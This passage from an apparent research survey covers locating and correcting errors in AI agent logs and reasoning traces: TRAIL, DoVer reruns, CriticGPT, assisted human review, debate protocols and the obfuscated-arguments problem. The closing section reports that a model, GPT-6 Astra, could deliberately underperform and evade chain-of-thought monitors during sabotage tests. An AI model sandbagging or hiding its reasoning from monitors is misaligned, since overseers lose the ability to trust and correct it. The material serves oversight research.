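TRAIL labels every error its annotators found in a log, rather than a single decisive step. Four annotators with software engineering experience marked 841 errors in 148 logs and gave each one a type. The logs come from GAIA and from SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. For the software tasks, the researchers gave the agent extra constraints, such as limits on output length, to cause more errors.

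Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a location accuracy of 54.6% on GAIA logs and 23.8% on software logs. When it also had to name the type of error, its accuracy fell to 18.3% and 5.0%. OpenAI's o3 located errors almost as well on GAIA, at 53.5%, but the software logs were too long for it. GPT-4.1, a chat model, reached 10.7% on GAIA. These models are from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't measure what current models can do.

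On TRAIL, unlike on DeltaBench, reasoning models other than o1 beat the chat models. Scores again fell as logs got longer. But TRAIL tests more than finding the cause of a failure. About 42% of its errors are formatting errors or departures from instructions, many of which had little effect on the run.

### Rerunning from a suspected step

A label is a guess about what would have happened, and a rerun can test it. Ma and colleagues' system, DoVer, does this for failed runs by GPT-4o agents:

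1. It splits the log into attempts, each consisting of a plan and the steps that carry it out.
2. For each attempt, a model names a suspect step and explains what went wrong.
3. The model rewrites the plan or the instruction at that step.
4. The system restores its state from just before the step, applies the edit and continues. It does this three times.

A diagnosis counts as confirmed if at least two of the three reruns succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents mostly carried out the edit but made little progress, and as unclear if, for example, they did not carry it out. The table gives percentages.

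| Tasks | Edited attempts | Successful reruns | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web tasks) | 72 | 17.6 | 15.3 | 4.2 | 13.9 | 66.7 |
| GAIA, Who&When questions | 99 | 17.6 | 16.2 | 5.1 | 21.2 | 57.6 |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5 | 34.9 | 12.7 | 23.8 | 28.6 |
| GSMPlus (school maths) | 198 | 49.0 | – | – | – | – |

Two methods that criticised the run only after it ended fixed none of the 26 failed GAIA runs from Who&When. This is evidence for going back to the suspected step, as DoVer does, but DoVer also had more chances to succeed because it made about four edited attempts per run and reran each one three times.

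The experiment has no control that reruns the agents without an edit, so a success after an edit could be due to a good diagnosis or a lucky second try. The same doubt applies to PaLM 2's backtracking in 2023. In this experiment, it is strongest for the maths problems, since the agents had solved 91% of them the first time and might have solved some of the rest on another attempt. Even confirmed diagnoses are affected. If reruns succeed 30% of the time regardless of the edit, about 22% of useless diagnoses will pass the two-out-of-three test. A correct diagnosis that raises the success rate only to 30% has the same 22% chance of passing.

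Newer studies have better controls. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) compares resuming just before the error with resuming from a random earlier step, and *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) includes a plain rerun as a separate condition.

In many of DoVer's unclear cases, the agents could not carry out a sensible correction. In one, the edit required the web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down a single page. After Ma and colleagues added the tool and fixed the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three of the unclear cases.

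Feedback can also reach the agent during the run, before it builds on the mistake. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a detector checked for tools that had failed without reporting an error and added a notice to their results. Four models completed 28.1% of 320 workflows with these notices and 10.9% without them. The notices also listed substitute tools, which the agents chose about half the time, so the gain comes from suggesting repairs as well as locating errors.

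*Wink* (2026) examined why coding agents failed to recover after a targeted correction. In the sample its researchers read, the most common reason was that the agent ignored the correction (37%). In other cases the agent stopped work too early (22%) or the tools or programming environment were faulty (19%). Ignoring a correction resembles the resistance that Jiang and colleagues found on exam questions, but faulty tools have no counterpart there. Such faults can stop an agent from carrying out an accurate correction that it has accepted.

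## Human overseers and where outside checking helps most

When neither a model nor a tool can find a fault, a person has to look for it. People miss many faults too, so researchers have tested whether criticism written by a model helps people find more.

### Model critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to criticise short summaries, each covering one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. People then listed as many faults as they could in summaries by a model, honest summaries by people, and summaries that people had written to mislead, with a flaw that was hard to notice. In half of the conditions, the reviewers also saw eight critiques by the model.

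Reviewers with this help wrote about 50% more critiques and took only slightly longer. They found fault with 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without help. They found the planted flaw in the misleading summaries 45% of the time with help and 27% without it, each with a standard error of 5 points.

Assistance barely changed the accuracy of reviewers' critiques. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so the longer lists of faults don't seem to come simply from reviewers accepting bad suggestions. But invalid critiques increased along with valid ones, from about 0.2 to 0.4 per summary. Even with help, reviewers missed more than half of the planted flaws.

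Saunders and colleagues also tested whether models could describe the flaws they recognised. A model wrote two summaries, and the experimenters chose between them using either the model's yes-or-no judgment of whether each had a flaw or its written critiques, with people deciding how serious each critique was. The yes-or-no judgment picked better summaries, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. The critiques should have had an advantage, because people threw out invalid ones, so the model could guess at flaws without penalty.

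Like the probe experiments, this suggests that the models detected some flaws without putting them into words. But Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might instead recognise the writing style of a person whose summaries often contained faults, and so judge the summary correctly without having any particular flaw to report.

The gap also depends on the task. Models were again better at judging an answer than at criticising it in a logic puzzle where critiques had to name a violated condition. They were better at criticising in six-digit addition, where critiques had to name a wrong digit and give its correct value.

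### CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic on code, a task closer to ordinary use. The critic, a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT, quotes passages from a program and comments on what is wrong with each. Contractors ranked its critiques, and training favoured the kinds they preferred.

The researchers used two sets of faulty programs. For the first set, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and checked that a critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The second set contained naturally occurring bugs that a contractor had already noticed in ChatGPT's code. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent around 50 minutes on each review.

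CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the reviewers writing fewer comments, and partly to gaps in their knowledge of particular code libraries. The reviewers were typical of the contractors who worked on ChatGPT, and McAleese and colleagues expect that some other people could outperform the models.

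Both sets of bugs are biased. CriticGPT was trained mostly on programs with inserted bugs, which gave it an advantage on the inserted set. The natural set contains only bugs that a person had already caught, so it leaves out the mistakes that people tend to miss.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Critiques with more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more false claims. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and changing the bonus for length when choosing one, but they did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

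In the joint condition, a person started from CriticGPT's critique and could edit it. People deleted comments often and added them less often. The joint reviews were about as thorough as the model's and much more thorough than unaided human reviews. They contained fewer invented or trivial problems than the model's reviews, but more than the human ones. The model therefore found most of the bugs, and people helped mostly by removing false alarms.

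McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second person gave "flawless" examples ratings that low only 6% of the time. Because the critic chose which examples to flag, the difference doesn't measure how much a critique improves a person's judgment of the same answer, but it does show that the critic was useful for deciding which answers to check again. In the other 76% of flagged cases, the reviewer spent time on a report that led to no substantial change.

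Most of the programs were short. McAleese and colleagues did not test bugs spread across many lines, which they expect to be harder to locate and explain.

### Research papers, court files and reasoning traces

Later studies use longer documents. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), the best model caught 71.6% of planted errors and several models together caught 83.3%. Different models therefore miss at least partly different errors. Combining their reports also combines their false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

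The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all cases of information missing from the paper. Omissions are hard to locate because no sentence contains them. The missing word "hypochlorite" in the word-sorting trace is easy to find because the question gives the full list of words, but a reader of a psychology paper has no such list to check against.

People and models also notice different kinds of fault. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, people wrote 80% of the comments about a paper's novelty or overall contribution, while AI systems focused on technical details. Reviewers at a large AI conference had a similar impression. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 46.6% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points that a person would probably have caught.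 These are the reviewers' opinions, and nobody knew how many faults the papers contained.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people doing a more routine task, checking whether debt-collection cases met a list of legal requirements. With an assistant that supplied citations, they made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and 48% fewer about the debtor's address, and worked 24% to 34% faster. Their precision generally rose, with no sign that they missed more problems. Checklists suit this kind of assistance because reviewers already know what to look for and only need to find it in the file.

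In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested whether the format of a reasoning trace helps people judge it. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, including a plain chain of thought, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of subproblems. The researchers planted one error in each of 42 traces. Fifty participants judged traces with and without errors, and had to name the faulty step and the type of mistake whenever they reported an error.

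Participants preferred the formats with plans and subproblems, but they were better at detecting and locating errors in a plain chain of thought. The preferred formats also led to more false alarms on correct traces, and participants trusted them and were less willing to check them. The traces averaged fewer than four steps, and the researchers kept only the 27 of 140 problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats. The result may not extend to long traces, where headings and subproblems could help a reader much more.

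Lim and colleagues' evidence is still a reason for caution about studies that only ask people which layout they like. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built a backtracking tool in which a person locates and comments on a faulty step, and the model continues from there, keeping the earlier steps. Users found it significantly more useful and easier to use than an ordinary chain of thought, but given Lim and colleagues' evidence, that doesn't establish that they locate more errors.

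### When both sides know there is a flaw but not where

These reviewers could all, in principle, read the whole document. Debate is a proposal for checking work that is too long or difficult for a person to review in full. Two AI systems argue about an answer, narrowing their disagreement to smaller and smaller claims, until a person can judge the last one without understanding the rest. Debate depends on the honest side being able to locate the other's error.

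In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could tell which step was at fault. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

RSA-2048, a number that is extremely hard to factor, illustrates the difficulty of locating an error. A quick test proves that it has prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater cannot tell which. Anyone who could always choose the right side could keep halving the range and find a factor in about a thousand choices. Binary search needs few judgments in principle, but it fails here because each judgment is as hard as the original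 problem.

The dishonest debater can also reply that the honest proof probably contains a mistake somewhere. The judge then sees two long arguments, and each debater objects to the other's but cannot point to a faulty step. Spot checks rarely show which argument is wrong. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is false, checking 20 at random finds it only 2% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, because the honest side could explain why its proof is much easier to check than the other's claims. Their physics examples are more worrying, since the honest and dishonest arguments looked alike. They also give a general recipe in which the dishonest debater chooses a relevant subclaim that would be true about half the time even if the main answer were wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the process on the subclaim. After many rounds,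 the argument rests on several false claims that each sounded reasonable.

They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a flaw, or if its conclusion would still hold despite a few flaws. A long proof that depends on every step meets neither condition, so the judge can't trust it.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to locate the flaw. The protocol works as follows:

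1. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives probabilities for which of them are true, including how they depend on one another.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim and states whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and the process repeats until a person can judge it directly.

Alice gains points when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error and loses points when she gets it wrong. In the last round, the protocol measures that error against the person's judgment. In earlier rounds, it compares Bob's estimate for a claim with his estimates for its subclaims.

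Suppose Alice's argument depends on ten subclaims all being true, and both sides know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and add that exactly one is false, which is enough to reject the conclusion. If Alice picks a subclaim at random for a person to judge and claims that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, averaging zero. Her average gain is positive only if she can tell the true subclaims from the false one better than Bob's odds imply. Bob can therefore defeat a bad argument by detecting that it contains an error, without knowing which subclaim is false.

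The difficulty is that Bob can treat a good argument the same way. To guarantee that an honest Alice wins, the theorem needs two assumptions. She must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and her argument must be stable. Let $z$ be the true answers to the subclaims, $z'$ a version with some answers changed, and $M$ the rule that draws the conclusion from them. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\epsilon > 0$,

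$$\Pr[z'_i \neq z_i] \le \epsilon \ \text{ for all } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr[M(z') \neq M(z)] \le \rho\,\epsilon.$$

When $\rho$ is small, small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. Overturning that majority would take flaws in a quarter of the supporting studies, so $\rho$ is 4, however many studies there are. An argument that needs all ten of its steps has a $\rho$ of 10, because the doubts about each step add together.

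Stability also affects how many debates training needs. With $d$ levels of subclaims, it takes on the order of $\rho^d$ debates to get a useful signal. For three levels, that is 64 debates when $\rho$ is 4 and 1,000 when it is 10. Choosing at random among ten subclaims at each level would also take about 1,000, so the protocol doesn't reduce the number of debates for a proof that needs every step. The bound on Bob's computation also contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per level. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so the guarantee that Bob needs only somewhat more computation than Alice holds only when $q$ is very small.

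Bob's ability to defeat a dishonest Alice does not depend on stability. When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects true claims along with false ones, which is safe but may not be useful. The guarantee is also an average over many questions and not a promise about each one. (An early version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which the version of July 2026 corrects.)

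Barnes, discussing *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the first version, wrote that the protocol does not solve her original examples. She had wanted a way to tell long, honest arguments from obfuscated ones, but the protocol rejects both. Irving agreed that the result should not much change anyone's view of how serious the problem is. He added that Alice and Bob need similar abilities, since a much stronger Alice could hide flaws that Bob has no way to suspect.

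Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean to check mathematical subclaims and debate to handle claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes another protocol, partly because stable arguments cover only some problems. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) raises another objection, that training may be unable to find a winning strategy even if one exists.

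Results with AI judges may not carry over to people either. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports this difference and finds that less confident judges benefit more from debate. Most debate experiments have used language models as judges, so they may underestimate how much people would gain.

### An illustrative model for allocating help

An overseer with limited time has to decide which of the three tasks to help with. A simple model makes the choice clearer, though its numbers are illustrative and come from no experiment. Let $D$ be the share of wrong answers that a system detects, $L$ the share of those whose error it locates, and $C$ the share of those that it then corrects. The share of wrong answers that it repairs is

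$$D \times L \times C.$$

If the rates of detection, localization and correction are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.5, their product is 0.14. Perfect detection would raise it to 0.20, perfect correction to 0.28 and perfect localization to 0.35. Perfecting the lowest of the three rates always raises the product the most.

Reviewers can rarely make either step perfect, so it matters more how much of their time a smaller improvement takes. If an hour of review could raise either localization from 0.4 to 0.6 or detection from 0.7 to 0.9, the repaired share would be 0.21 with better localization and 0.18 with better detection. If the same hour could raise detection to 0.9 but localization only to 0.45, improving detection would be the better choice.

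The product leaves out the harm done to right answers, which the earlier formula for the change in accuracy after backtracking includes. If $F$ is the share of right answers that the system wrongly flags and $B$ the share of those that it then makes wrong, that formula becomes, with $a$ again the starting accuracy,

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,D\,L\,C - a\,F\,B.$$

Suppose $F$ and $B$ are both 0.3. Perfect detection sets $D$ to 1 and $F$ to 0, perfect localization changes only $L$, and perfect correction changes only $C$. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

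| Starting accuracy | No help | Perfect detection | Perfect localization | Perfect correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +7.1 | +14.0 | +21.8 | +16.9 |
| 80% | −4.4 | +4.0 | −0.2 | −1.6 |

For the weak model, localization is still the best thing to improve. For the strong one, only better detection stops the loop from doing harm. With these numbers, detection becomes more valuable than localization once the starting accuracy passes 62.5%. (A corrector that also never damaged a right answer would do better still for the strong model, at +5.6 points.)

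When there is no reliable way to tell whether an answer is correct, the first priority is usually detecting errors, as the failure of Thought-ICS without its oracle showed. A person can help there even if they can only tell good answers from bad ones.

When software tests or an answer key determine whether an answer is correct, $D$ is 1 and $F$ is 0. The system in the example then repairs 20% of wrong answers. Perfect localization would raise that to 50%, and perfect correction to 40%, so a reviewer's time is better spent locating errors than correcting them. GPT-4 repaired its failed programs much more often when humans explained the failures, although those explanations included more than the error's location. But test results or an answer key also make it easy to discard a wrong answer and try again. If a fresh attempt succeeds 30% of the time, it beats the unaided repair rate of 20% and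 needs no reviewer.

On the hardest problems, weak correction limits how many wrong answers the system can repair. If $C$ is only 0.1, it repairs 2.8% of them. Perfect localization would raise this to 7%, and perfect correction would raise it to 28%. Most of GPT-4's repairs to competition programs failed even with human explanations, and models sometimes fail to use good feedback. A stronger model or a suggested repair will probably help more here than better information about where the error is.

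The model probably overstates the benefit of improving one task at a time, because the rates depend on one another. The errors that a system misses are often subtle, so they would also be harder to locate and correct. If perfect detection caught the remaining 30% of errors, but the system located and corrected these at half the usual rate for each task, the repaired share would rise from 14% to 15.5%, not 20%. The product also omits answers that a language model gets right by solving the problem again without finding its mistake.

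### Traces that do not reflect the reasoning

Localization also assumes that the trace accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. Lim and colleagues note that a chain of thought can misrepresent the factors that determined an answer. If those factors don't appear in the trace, correcting a faulty step may leave the answer unchanged. The model could also reach an answer in an unacceptable way and still produce a trace with no faulty steps.

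This matters more when an overseer reads the trace to learn what the model was trying to do than when the steps are themselves the product. The validity of a proof or program doesn't depend on how the model found it. The trace also clearly influences the answer in many ordinary problems, as the experiments that cut traces at different points showed.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest current models, reports lower monitorability than for GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that observers are less able to detect misbehaviour from Astra's chain of thought. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes avoided detection during sabotage tasks. The model card calls the decrease "substantial", as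 quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor, and OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking text. Because the tests concern concealment rather than accidental errors such as arithmetic slips, they are weak evidence that overseers will find honest mistakes harder to locate. They are better evidence that a clean trace doesn't prove good conduct, and OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.
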